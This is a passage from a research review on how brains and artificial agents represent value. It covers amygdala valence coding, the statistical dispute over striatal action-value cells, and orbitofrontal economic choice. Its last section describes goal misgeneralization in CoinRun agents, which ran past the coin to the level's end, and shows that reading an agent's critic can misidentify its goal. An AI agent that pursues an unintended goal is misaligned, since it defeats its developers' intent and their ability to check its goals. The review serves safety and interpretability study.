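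Juice was the only outcome in that task, so it tested value rather than valence. Zhang and Li (2018), in *Population coding of valence in the basolateral amygdala*, imaged 756 cells in six mice while giving them water and puffs of air. Of the cells that these outcomes excited, 47% responded only to water, 31% only to the air-puff and 22% to both. So far, this looks like dedicated coding, with some cells that code salience.

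The cells' roles looked much less fixed once the mice learned which tone predicted which outcome. During learning, the population's response to the tone that predicted water came to resemble its response to water. When Zhang and Li swapped the outcomes, the population's responses to the tones moved away from their earlier pattern as the mice changed their licking and blinking. The averaged neural and behavioural curves correlated at 0.96 and 0.98 for the two swaps, and the neural change usually came first. The match was weaker across individual change points, where the timing of the neural change explained only 42% of the variation in the timing of the behavioural change.

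Few cells kept their role through the swap. Of the cells that had responded to both water and the tone predicting it, only 25% responded to both water and its new tone afterwards. The figure for the air-puff was 39%. Noise must account for some of the turnover, since a cell had to pass two significance tests before the swap and two more after it. Even so, a read-out that relied on a handful of cells chosen before the swap could easily fail. Reading the whole population was more likely to work, although it also distinguished the tones less reliably after the swap until the mice had relearned them.

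Counts of valence cells are also doubtful because animals usually behave differently after good and bad cues. A cell that fires whenever a rat freezes will look like a "bad" cell if the rat freezes only at the bad cue. Kyriazi's thesis, *Multidimensional coding by neurons of the basolateral amygdala and prefrontal cortex* (2020), used a task in which rats could respond in different ways to the same cue, and found that a cell's response to the cue could be separated from its activity during the behaviour. Valence-coding cells were no more common than expected by chance, yet the population's valence signal during the cue resembled its signal during the behaviour. This is the most direct evidence from rodent experiments that a population can carry a valence signal without a special class of valence cells.

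### Average activity in the human amygdala

Brain scans of people seem to show the opposite. In *Neural representation of emotional valence in human amygdala and surrounding regions*, Bo, Cui and colleagues (2026) scanned 20 people as they looked at 60 pleasant, neutral and unpleasant photographs. They tried to predict how pleasant each picture was from either the amygdala's average activity or a weighted sum of activity across its voxels, the small cubes of tissue that a scanner measures. If some voxels respond more to pleasant pictures and others to unpleasant ones, the weighted sum should predict better, because averaging mixes the two groups.

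The weighted sum's predictions correlated with the pictures' ratings at 0.164 in people whose data were not used in the fitting, compared with 0.157 for the plain average, and the difference was not significant. Almost all the voxels in the core of the amygdala (98.8%) responded more to unpleasant pictures. The weighted sum did significantly better only when Bo and colleagues widened the region to include a layer of tissue beyond the amygdala's outer boundary. In that wider region, still only 18.9% of voxels responded more to pleasant pictures, and most of those were outside the core.

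This is weak evidence against mixed populations in the human amygdala. Each voxel was originally 3.5 millimetres across and contained a great many cells, so a small majority of "bad" cells in every voxel could make the whole region look negative, as Bo and colleagues acknowledge. Both read-outs were also poor, since a correlation of 0.16 explains less than 3% of the variation in ratings. Recordings from single human cells fit the animal results better. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes amygdala cells whose firing followed people's own liking for odours and seemed to combine it with the odours' identity, though most of the odours were pleasant.

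### When a valence direction works on new stimuli

The invented cells also show why some mixed codes transfer and others don't. Suppose a researcher records responses only to sounds and defines the valence direction as the average response to good sounds minus the average response to bad ones. For cells A and B, this direction is (4, 4). Projecting the pictures onto it gives 4×5 + 4×11 = 64 for the good picture and 4×1 + 4×7 = 32 for the bad one, the same values as for the sounds. A direction computed only from sounds therefore also separates the good picture from the bad one.

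For cells C and D, the difference is (10, 0), and both pictures project to zero, so the read-out would work perfectly for sounds but be useless for pictures. Neuroscientists call the code in A and B abstract because the valence direction is the same for every stimulus. The code in C and D is stimulus-bound. A read-out fitted on all four stimuli works perfectly for both pairs of cells, so the researcher can't tell from a high score on familiar stimuli which kind of code a region has, but can tell by testing the read-out on stimuli not used to fit it.

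A − B shows which sense is involved, because it is 6 for any sound and −6 for any picture, whether good or bad. The directions A + B and A − B are at right angles, so one reading can change without changing the other. Separate read-outs therefore don't need separate cells, since these two use the same pair.

O'Neill, Posani and colleagues (2023), in *The representational geometry of emotional states in basolateral amygdala*, looked for valence carried by mixed populations of cells in mice. Unpleasant stimuli made the mice tremble and retreat into a virtual burrow. When the team inactivated the basolateral amygdala, the mice still did both, but no more for unpleasant stimuli than for neutral ones. Most cells in the region responded to a mixture of the stimulus's identity, its valence and what the mouse was doing. The population still carried these variables when the team left apparently specialised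 cells out of the analysis.

Daniel Salzman, one of the researchers, reported in a talk that the valence direction also carried over between conditions and lay at right angles to the direction for trembling (abstract in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Representational geometry cognitive and emotional states*). Trembling would therefore not register as a bad stimulus in a read-out along the valence direction. This is the same geometry as that of cells A and B, found in a real brain, and it partly addresses the concern from Kyriazi's experiment that valence read-outs may pick up behaviour.

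The same brain region can contain both an abstract value code and one tied to particular stimuli. In *A view-based decision mechanism for rewards in the primate amygdala*, Grabenhorst, Ponce-Alvarez and colleagues (2023) recorded 233 cells as monkeys looked at two objects in turn and chose between them. An object's value depended on the probability and size of its reward on that trial. The team found 48 object-value cells, which tracked the value of one object and ignored the other, and 69 view-based cells, which tracked the value of whichever object the monkey was looking at.

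A decoder trained on one object could read the other object's value from view-based cells but not from object-value cells. This result nearly follows from how the researchers chose the cells, since they defined view-based cells as those that responded to the value of both objects. A separate analysis is more informative because it used all the recorded cells in three parts of the amygdala. The population's patterns for the two objects' values were unrelated in the dorsal lateral nucleus, where sensory information enters, but related in the basolateral nucleus, which is further along. The area in between showed a mixture.

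Grabenhorst and colleagues also found that the cells' preferences varied along a continuum, so the number of cells of each type depended on where they set the boundaries between categories. For the second object, the same method gave 53 object-value cells and 80 view-based cells. Estimating each cell's response to both objects in one model gave 54 object-value cells and 97 view-based cells.

A cell that responds to several objects may still not track overall value. *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* describes some monkey amygdala cells that responded to cues for a reward's probability but hardly at all to cues for its size, and others that did the reverse. A read-out built from cells that track only probability would rate a more likely reward above a less likely one, regardless of size.

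Peter, Kim and DiCarlo (2026), in *An image computable characterization of the non conditioned linkage of visual drive*, could partly predict from an image alone whether it would activate monkey amygdala sites that prefer good outcomes or sites that prefer bad ones. If valence and appearance are linked in this way, a valence direction may work on new pictures because they look like the old ones. A convincing transfer test therefore needs stimuli that have little in common except their valence.

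### Differences between regions

Mohanta and Tye describe the cortex's code as distributed and the amygdala's as compact, meaning that it reduces many kinds of stimulus to a good-or-bad dimension. The highest share of valence cells in these studies comes from another part of the amygdala, the central nucleus. In mice that learned about pleasant and unpleasant outcomes, *Valence and salience encoding in the central amygdala* classes about 65% of cells there as coding an outcome's valence and about 15% as coding its salience. Reviewers objected that valence and salience are hard to separate in this experiment because the outcomes involved different senses and the researchers didn't vary their strength or include neutral cues. Their objection seems right, and the results also don't meet Mohanta and Tye's requirement that a valence response be separable from the sense involved.

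*A stable, distributed code for cue value in mouse cortex* (Ottenheimer, Hjort and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest comparison for the cortex and used recordings of 5,332 cells across 11 brain regions in five mice. The mice learned two sets of three odours. In each set, one odour always led to a reward, one did so half the time and one never did. The researchers compared the response of each cell that signalled an odour with 153 possible patterns across the six odours. In one of these patterns, called ranked value, the response grows with the chance of reward and is the same for both sets.

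Ranked value was the best-fitting pattern for 14% of cells, compared with the fewer than 1% expected if cells had been spread evenly over the patterns. Patterns close to ranked value fitted another 35% best, and a further 14% of cells responded equally to all six odours. Value cells also gave better estimates than the other groups when researchers used them to estimate the value of an odour left out of the fitting. So in this task a minority of cells carried a fairly abstract value signal, and a larger number carried rougher versions of it.

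"Distributed" here mostly means spread across regions. The share of value cells was similar nearly everywhere, though slightly higher in the prefrontal cortex than in motor or olfactory areas. The team could read value equally well from every region when they used equal numbers of preselected value cells. This suggests that value cells are much alike across regions, but it doesn't show how easily value could be read from an unselected sample in each region. None of the odours predicted anything unpleasant, so these cells track expected reward and may or may not respond to bad outcomes in the opposite way.

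Kyriazi's thesis directly compares the amygdala with the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, in rats. Both regions carried valence, but prelimbic cells distinguished particular kinds of trial better. Differences within the amygdala were just as marked. Cells in its lateral nucleus responded strongly to a few features of the task, while those in its basolateral nucleus responded weakly to many, much as the prelimbic cells did. The divide between compact and distributed coding may therefore fall between nuclei within the amygdala rather than between the amygdala and the prelimbic cortex.

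The ventral hippocampus is the clearest case of a region without an abstract valence code. To look for such a code, Biane and colleagues tested whether different rewards produce similar activity, whether a cue takes on the activity of the outcome it predicts, and whether activity changes when a liked taste becomes unpleasant. The review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* reports that sugar and female mouse urine, both attractive to male mice, activated separate groups of cells. The response to a given stimulus also stayed much the same when its valence was reversed. The cells also signalled stimulus intensity, according to the meeting report *Bridging neurobiological mechanisms and translational applications in cognitive science*, and their representations of stimulus identity lasted for days.

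Like a read-out from the odour cells of the cortical amygdala, a read-out of valence from this region would fail on new stimuli, even if it worked well on familiar ones. It would also still label a taste as good after the animal had learned to dislike it.

Other work seems to contradict Biane and colleagues. *Hippocampal cells segregate positive and negative engrams* reports that ventral hippocampal cells active in good experiences form a separate group from those active in bad ones. The review *Memory consolidation from a reinforcement learning perspective* cites robust value signals in the same region in mice. *Hierarchical Distribution of Reward Representation in the Cortical and Hippocampal Regions* compared several brain regions and found that hippocampal activity best indicated whether a reward had just arrived.

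These findings are probably compatible with a stimulus-bound code, which would also produce separate groups of cells for one good and one bad experience. Cells can likewise signal that water has arrived, or how likely it is, without responding the same way to any other good thing. The experiments by Biane and colleagues are the most informative ones on this region because they varied the stimulus and its valence separately.

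Both kinds of code are useful to a brain. Mohanta and Tye point out that the hippocampus helps to tell similar experiences apart, which is the opposite of grouping them as good or bad. Separate representations also let an animal change how it values one food without changing how it values the rest. An abstract code loses some of this detail but lets an animal apply what it has learned to things it has never encountered.

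### How far cells fall into types

Cells with mixed selectivity can still fall into distinct types. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, distinguish categorical populations, in which many cells share the same few mixtures of variables, from category-free ones, in which the mixtures vary continuously from cell to cell. The groups that Hirokawa and colleagues found in the rat orbitofrontal cortex look categorical. The continuum that Grabenhorst and colleagues found in the monkey amygdala looks much less so, even though the cells at its two ends behave very differently.

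If cells mix valence with other signals in continuously varying proportions, some will happen to respond to valence and almost nothing else. Individual cells like these are therefore weak evidence for dedicated coding. To show that they are a separate type, a researcher needs to find more of them than the continuous spread would produce, or to find something else that they share. The genetic markers in the amygdala are good evidence of the second kind, but the marked groups contain many exceptions.

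The number of variables in an experiment also affects whether cells appear dedicated or mixed. Salzman said in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Decoding emotion* (2025), "If you measure or manipulate enough variables, you often see mixed selectivity." An experiment with only one good and one bad outcome can make cells look dedicated because there is nothing else for them to respond to. Measuring many variables can make unresponsive cells look mixed. A cell that responds to nothing has about a one-in-four chance of passing at least two of 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, and would then be counted as mixed if the analysis didn't correct for multiple tests.

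Together, the two bodies of evidence support a difference of degree between dedicated and mixed coding, and the balance varies by region. Parts of the amygdala contain groups of cells that respond clearly more strongly to either good or bad outcomes, and mixed cells there can carry valence in a form that transfers to new conditions. In the mouse cortex, value cells are a scattered minority. In the ventral hippocampus, the best experiments found signals only for the identities of particular stimuli, so recording more cells there would probably not produce a valence read-out that works on new stimuli.

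## How an apparent value signal in the brain can be something else

Most of the evidence that the brain represents value, in both single cells and whole populations, is activity that rises and falls with the reward an animal should be expecting. But activity unrelated to value can do the same. The best-documented dispute over this problem is about whether cells in the striatum represent action values, the reward an animal expects from each available action.

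In a typical experiment, a rat or monkey chooses repeatedly between two actions, such as going left or right. Each action is rewarded with some probability, which stays the same for a block of trials and then changes without warning. Researchers can't observe the animal's estimates of the two actions' values, so they infer them from its choices and rewards. They usually assume that after each choice, the estimate for the chosen action changes by a fixed fraction of the prediction error, much as in Dabney and colleagues' model of dopamine cells. They then use regression to test whether each cell's spike count is related to the two estimated values. If it is significantly related to exactly one of them, they classify the cell as an action-value cell. In several prominent studies, 10 to 40% of striatal cells met this criterion, depending on the significance threshold.

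In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) tested the method on simulated cells that had no connection to the task. Each cell's firing rate took a small random step on every trial, so it drifted over the session. The method labelled 42% of these cells as action-value cells, when just under 10% would be expected by chance. It also labelled 42% of the simulated cells that did encode an action value.

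Real recordings gave similar results. The researchers compared the activity of 89 cells from a monkey's motor cortex and 39 from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats with action values from unrelated simulated sessions. The method classified 36% of the motor cortex cells and 23% of the auditory cortex cells as "action-value cells", even though the anaesthetised rats were not making choices. In recordings from the rat basal ganglia, the group of regions that includes the striatum, 43% of cells appeared to encode values from sessions that the rats had never experienced.

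### How drift produces a false correlation

Suppose that on every trial one coin moves a cell's firing rate up or down by 1, and a second coin does the same to the value of an action. (The units don't matter.) Eight flips of each might give these two series:

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

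The two coins are unrelated, but their series correlate at 0.73, which would be significant at the 5% level if the eight trials were independent. Both series climbed because both coins happened to land heads six times. If the second coin had landed mostly tails, the correlation would probably have been negative, and a researcher could have reported a cell that fires less as value rises.

The significance test is valid only if the errors left after fitting the regression are independent from trial to trial, and a drifting cell breaks this condition. If its rate is 4 on trial 6, it can only be 3 or 5 on trial 7, so trial 7 adds little new information, but the test counts it as an independent observation. The test therefore underestimates how strong a relationship could arise by chance. Learned values also change slowly, because each is a running average of past rewards, and two slow trends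 have a good chance of correlating over one session.

Longer experiments don't solve this. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks, the share of false value cells did not fall. For random walks, the share should even rise, because the threshold for significance drops with every added trial while the drift continues. Looking for strong effects doesn't help much either. In their published reply to reviewers, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein report that the drifting cells fit the values better, on average, than the simulated cells that truly encoded them.

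### What survived the correction

The paper's main correction is to test whether a cell's activity matches the values from its own session better than it matches values from other sessions, which change just as slowly but are irrelevant to that cell. A cell that encodes value should pass. With this correction, the test classified drifting cells as value cells only about as often as chance predicts, and it detected 29% of the simulated cells that truly encoded value.

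Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied a corrected test to 214 cells from the rat basal ganglia, using the values from the rats' own sessions. The standard regression had classified 32% of the cells as action-value cells at the 1% significance level. The corrected test classified 3.6% as action-value cells, when about 2% would pass by chance. They concluded that nobody had yet shown that striatal cells encode action values.

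This shows that the standard method can't be trusted, but it is much weaker evidence that striatal cells carry no action values. In the pair's simulations, the test misses about 70% of true value cells. The recordings also came from the nucleus accumbens (the lower part of the striatum) and the ventral pallidum (which receives its output), where the researchers who made them had already reported little action-value coding. Reviewers raised both objections. The pair could not test the upper striatum, where earlier studies had reported more action-value cells, because the raw data were not public.

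The reply came from a group with recordings of its own to defend. Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, reanalysed data from 27 rats that had chosen between two arms of a maze. They looked at the last two seconds before the rats could move off, which left 2,613 sufficiently active cells in eight regions. They used four tests:

- **Session permutation** compares each cell with values from other real sessions, as Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had done.
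- **Pseudosessions** replace the other sessions with simulated ones, which a learning model generates with the same block structure.
- **Fourier phase randomisation** breaks the cell's activity into slow and fast waves, shifts each wave by a random amount and adds them up again. The result drifts as much as the original, but at different times.
- **Amplitude-adjusted randomisation** does the same while keeping the original spike counts.

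On simulated cells with no value signal, all four tests gave about the expected 5% false positives, while the ordinary regression gave more than 10%. On the real data, the last three tests found more action-value cells than chance predicts in the dorsomedial and ventral striatum, four areas of frontal cortex and the hippocampus, but not in the dorsolateral striatum. Session permutation found somewhat smaller shares of these cells, though still above chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus. That test may be too strict here because the better arm always switched sides between blocks, so the values in one session often resembled those in another. Around the time of the outcome, all four tests detected signals in all eight regions for the value of the action the rat had chosen.

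The share of cells that appear to signal value can be above chance and still be small. With 782 cells from the orbitofrontal cortex, about 6.5% would be enough to differ significantly from the 5% expected by chance, while with 68 from the ventral striatum, the share would have to reach about 12%. The reanalysis makes it very unlikely that drift explains all the apparent value signals, but it doesn't confirm the original counts.

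In a later, larger experiment, Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025, *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*) recorded 5,109 striatal cells in eight mice that worked for direct stimulation of their dopamine cells. They compared each cell with null data that kept the drift, and classed 20.2% as encoding an action value. The share was 27.3% in the middle part of the caudoputamen (the upper striatum) and 13.6% in the nucleus accumbens. They could barely read action values from groups of cells in the ventral pallidum. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had therefore run their test in about the least favourable part of the system. Striatal activity probably does track action values beyond what drift can explain.

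### Separating value from policy

If a cell passes the drift tests, its activity is related to the task, but it could still be tracking something correlated with value. The most troublesome candidate is the policy, the probability of choosing each action, because an animal that learns that going left is well rewarded will also go left more often.

An animal can learn a good policy without estimating any action's value. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that stores a single number W and chooses left with probability P = 1/(1 + e^−W). After each trial, W changes by

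α(2R − 1)(a − P)

where α is the learning rate, R is 1 for a reward and 0 for nothing, and a is 1 if the learner went left and 0 if it went right. The learner starts at W = 0, so P is 0.5. With α = 0.17, a rewarded left choice raises W by 0.17 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.085, and P rises to 0.52. An unrewarded left choice lowers W by the same amount. The learner comes to prefer the better action, but it stores nothing about how much either one pays.

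The pair then simulated cells that tracked P and analysed them by the standard method, which labelled 38% of them as action-value cells. P rises with the value of left and falls with the value of right, so these cells should have been related to both values. But spike counts are noisy, so often only one of the two relationships reached significance, and the method treats a non-significant result as no relationship. Adding the animal's choice to the regression reduced the mislabelled share only to 36%.

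The solution they propose is to show the animal one of four cues on each trial, in random order, with each cue announcing a different pair of reward probabilities:

| Cue | Left pays | Right pays | Sum | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | +0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | +0.4 |

Cues A and C should produce the same preference for right, so a policy cell should respond equally to them, while a cell that encodes the value of left should respond more to C. A policy cell's activity follows the difference between the values of the two actions, a cell that tracks the value of the whole situation follows their sum, and an action-value cell follows both. A test that required both relationships identified 32% of simulated action-value cells, 5% of policy cells and almost no drifting cells. Researchers must use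 the true reward probabilities, and only after the animal has learned them, because values estimated from behaviour change slowly even when the cues come in random order.

This design works only if animals choose according to the difference between the values. If they choose by the ratio, A and C produce different preferences, and a policy cell could be mistaken for a value cell. One of the paper's reviewers suggested comparing a choice between offers worth 8 and 2 with a choice between offers worth 4 and 1. The ratio is the same, so a policy cell should respond equally in both cases, but a cell that encodes the first offer's value should respond half as strongly when that offer is worth 4. Researchers therefore need a good model of how the animal chooses before they can separate policy from value.

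In the recordings that Shin and colleagues reanalysed, most action-value cells also tracked the sum of the action values, the difference between them, or both. Depending on the region, 0% to 23% tracked only an action value. But in every rat region the signals for the sum were stronger than those for the difference, which is hard to explain if the cells encode only policy. In the monkey's dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the signals for the difference were stronger.

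Reviewers of the paper by Shin and colleagues doubted that it makes sense to ask which of these variables a cell "really" encodes, since each is a combination of the others. The value of the left option is half the sum of the two options' values plus half their difference (left minus right), so researchers could read it from mixed cells, as they can with valence. That seems right if the aim is only to read value, but it doesn't settle how the brain chooses. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues found that value-based and policy-based models explained their mice's choices equally well.

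### Movement, vigour, salience and confidence

Animals also move differently for better rewards, so a cell that controls movement can look like a value cell. Researchers can separate the two by changing the movement while keeping the value the same. In *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways*, mice judged whether an interval had lasted 2 or 8 seconds by choosing the left or right lever. The researchers then swapped which lever was correct for each interval on the same day. The timing and expected reward of an 8-second trial stayed the same, but the mouse had to move in the opposite direction. A value cell should therefore respond as it did before the swap, while a movement cell should reverse its response.

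The opposite approach is to keep the movement the same and change its reward. In *Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions*, mice earned rewards for two forelimb actions, then for only one of them, then for only the other. The mice changed how often they made each action, but researchers could identify the action from activity in the striatum whether or not it was being rewarded. Vigour is harder to control, because an animal may make the same movement faster or more forcefully when the reward is larger. Researchers can compare trials with equally fast movements but different rewards, but this doesn't control for muscle activity or effort that they didn't measure.

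Separating value from salience, or how important a trial is to the animal, requires penalties as well as rewards. In 2004 Matthew Roesch and Carl Olson promised monkeys a large or small drink and threatened them with a long or short time-out. A larger drink makes a trial better and a longer time-out makes it worse, but both make it more important. Cells in the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, fired more when either the drink was larger or the time-out was longer, while cells in the orbitofrontal cortex tracked value.

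To separate value from confidence, researchers have to vary the size of the reward independently of the difficulty of the decision. An animal that is 90% sure of earning two drops expects 1.8 drops, and so does one that is 60% sure of earning three. A value cell should respond equally in the two cases, and a confidence cell should not. Hirokawa and colleagues varied both reward size and difficulty in an odour task for rats.

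### Choosing without computing value

All these designs assume that there is a value to find. Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that in many tasks there may be none. They define value as a single number for an item's worth, on a scale that applies to any kind of good. They accept that the brain can compute such a number when it has to, for example to decide between two similar options, but doubt that it normally does.

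People can often choose without giving each option an overall value. Someone comparing flats can pick the cheapest, and look at size only if the prices are close. Rules like this explain many oddities of human choice, and in laboratory studies people tend to compare options one attribute at a time instead of adding up each option's merits. Some people also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no fixed set of values can reproduce.

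In the actor-critic design from reinforcement learning, one part (the critic) estimates the value of the current state, and another (the actor) learns which actions to take. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Hayden and Niv point out that the actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It chooses perfectly, but you can't tell from its weights that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

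Recordings that seem to show value signals can have other explanations. In an early study of the orbitofrontal cortex, cells responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. This pattern looks more like the result of comparing the rewards than an input to the comparison, although a value signal that rescales to the range of available rewards would behave the same way. If an experiment uses only a few rewards, the activity of cells that encode which reward is coming will sometimes correlate with value by chance.

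Hayden and Niv propose a test for this last problem. If one picture signals 0.1 ml of juice, then in a cell that encodes value, a new combination of two such pictures should produce the same response as a single picture that signals 0.2 ml. They knew of no experiment that had tried this. A cell that passed the test would be very unlikely to be encoding the identity of a familiar picture, but it might still be encoding the volume of juice, so a convincing test would have to combine different goods.

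The best evidence that these cells signal value comes from intervening on them. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* reports that the value signals there affect what monkeys choose. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, report that the region also contributes to comparing the options. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* adds that electrical stimulation of the region can bias or disrupt decisions. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad also found cells that track a single juice on offer. A comparison would need these signals as input, and Hayden and Niv say this input stage is missing.

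The evidence from inactivating the region is less consistent. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports a negative result for one part of it, and *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* describes the results of lesions and inactivation as conflicting. As in the amygdala, stimulation results are ambiguous, because stimulating cells that encode preference or a juice's identity could also bias choices. The monkeys' chosen-value cells are harder to explain as something else, because they responded similarly to different juices of equal worth. The brain therefore probably computes something close to economic value in juice-choice tasks, but observing that an animal makes choices is not enough to show this.

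Hayden and Niv's argument explicitly excludes the state value V, which estimates how well things are going, and the critic in their own example computes it. If they are right, we should expect trouble reading the worth of each option from whatever selects actions, but their argument gives no reason to doubt that a system can hold a readable estimate of V.

### Controls for a value read-out

Researchers who look for slow variables in the brain now routinely compare their results with null data that keep the drift in the recordings. Shuffling the trials removes that drift, so drift alone can make the real data stand out from the shuffled data. *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* reports this problem and instead shifts each cell's whole recording in time, wrapping the end around to the beginning. This keeps nearly all of the drift, but the test may be too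 strict when the signal of interest is also slow.

Testing a read-out on held-out trials, the usual safeguard in machine learning, doesn't solve the problem either if those trials come from the same session, because they share its drift with the trials used for fitting. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* warns that such drift can produce false positives even with proper cross-validation, and compares each session with 1,000 pseudosessions. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* also uses pseudosessions, and notes that one source of drift is movement of the recording probe in the brain. Some papers, such as *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice*, still use session permutation.

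Whichever null researchers choose, they should first try the whole procedure on data that can't contain the signal, as both sides of the striatum dispute did. Plausible corrections often fail this test. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein still found apparent value cells in unrelated recordings when they shuffled spikes only within blocks, and again when they added earlier spike counts to the regression. Researchers should also check how many real signals the procedure misses. Otherwise, they may mistake a weak test's negative result for evidence that the signal is absent.

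*Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* instead uses the change in activity between consecutive trials to predict the change in value. In the coin-flip example, the levels correlate at 0.73 but the changes correlate at −0.4, which is far from significant with seven pairs. The researchers applied this read-out to mouse cells and to the units of artificial networks trained by reinforcement learning, since a network with memory can also carry slow trends.

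Drift should be easier to deal with in an artificial network, because researchers can reset the network and present the same situations in any order. Policy, confidence and salience remain hard to separate from value. Training a network to earn reward ties its choices to value, just as learning does in an animal, and a statistical correction can separate the two only if they vary separately in some of the test cases.

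## Reinforcement learning agents whose value estimate and behaviour disagree

Some artificial agents output a value estimate, so researchers can read it without fitting a probe. In an actor-critic agent, the actor turns an observation, such as a frame of a video game, into a probability for each possible action, and the critic turns the same observation into a single number, its estimate of V(s). Because researchers also know which quantity the critic was trained to estimate, these agents are a favourable case for testing whether reading a value estimate is enough to learn an agent's goal.

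### How the critic trains the actor

After the agent has played for a while, the training program compares each of the critic's estimates with a target built from the rewards that followed, and adjusts the critic to shrink the squared difference. The actor learns from the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than the critic's estimate. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, give the formula that the popular algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) uses for the advantage at step t:

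Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Each δ is a prediction error, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later errors count. Training makes actions more likely when their advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative.

The actor can still learn when the critic is wrong. Suppose an agent at a fork goes left or right equally often. Going left gives a reward of 10, going right gives 4, and the episode ends. An accurate critic gives the fork a value of 7, so the advantages are +3 and −3. If the critic's estimate were stuck at 0, the advantages would be +10 and +4, and training would reinforce both turns, but left more than right. The average shift towards left would be the same in both cases, because it depends only on the difference between the two advantages, which is 6. A bad estimate of the current state therefore makes learning noisier without changing what the actor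 learns on average. Errors do more harm when the critic overrates the state that an action leads to, because that estimate is used in place of rewards the agent hasn't collected yet.

After training, only the actor chooses actions, so a developer can delete the critic's output without changing how the agent plays. Some developers train without a learned critic at all. *WCM* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, reports an experiment in which one model was trained with its value estimate fixed at zero and another with a learned critic. When the two performed similarly in familiar conditions, the model without the learned critic did better in unfamiliar ones. For language models, Shan and colleagues describe a shift towards methods such as GRPO, which samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. A model trained this way has no critic to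 read, so researchers have to fit value probes to its activations.

### What the critic and the actor learned in CoinRun

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for collecting the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They did collect the coin somewhat more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have by accident. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, meaning that in a new situation the agent keeps its abilities but pursues something other than the reward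 it learned from.

To find out what the critic had learned, the researchers compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers also measured how much each part of the image affected the estimate, and the end wall had at least as much effect as the coin.

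A safety researcher who read this critic might conclude that the agent wanted to reach the wall rather than the coin, which the developers had intended as its goal and rewarded. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. An agent that pursued what the critic valued should have stopped at the wall, or come back to it after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and each time went through and kept moving right. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. A correct reading of the critic would therefore have given the wrong goal for the actor, whose behaviour fitted "move right".

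Some of this mismatch would appear even in a perfectly trained agent. In the corridor example, s2 had the highest value, and the agent got its reward by leaving s2. Likewise, during CoinRun training the value should be highest just short of the coin, where the best move is another step to the right. V peaks where the expected return is highest, and the agent won't necessarily stay there. So the agent's run through the wall is weaker evidence than its failure to come back, and even that failure occurred in a region the actor had never visited in training. However, the actor doesn't use the critic's output to choose its moves, so nothing makes the two generalise in the same way. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent could therefore pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values.

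To support their broader claim that the agent pursues a goal at all, Langosco and colleagues need to distinguish a misdirected agent from an incompetent one. They propose comparing how probable the agent's path is if it came from an agent seeking some goal, averaged over possible goals, with how probable it is if it came from an arbitrary fixed policy. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's old position had a negative log probability of 14.1 under the first assumption and 30 under the second, so goal-seeking was by far the better explanation. For a path on which the agent got stuck, the figures were 72 and 69, which slightly favours the arbitrary policy. The test uses only behaviour, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

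The wrong goal was also surprisingly easy to prevent in CoinRun. The agent missed the coin far less often when the researchers randomized its position in just 2% of the training levels.

### Different information in the actor and the critic

In many agents, the actor and the critic share most of a network and have separate outputs only at the end. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) compared such agents with ones that had two separate networks. It used Procgen, a collection of 16 games that includes CoinRun, and measured how much each network's activations revealed about four things. The table shows how these measurements changed when PPO agents had separate networks instead of a shared one.

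| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two observations | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations came one after the other | −96% | +324% |

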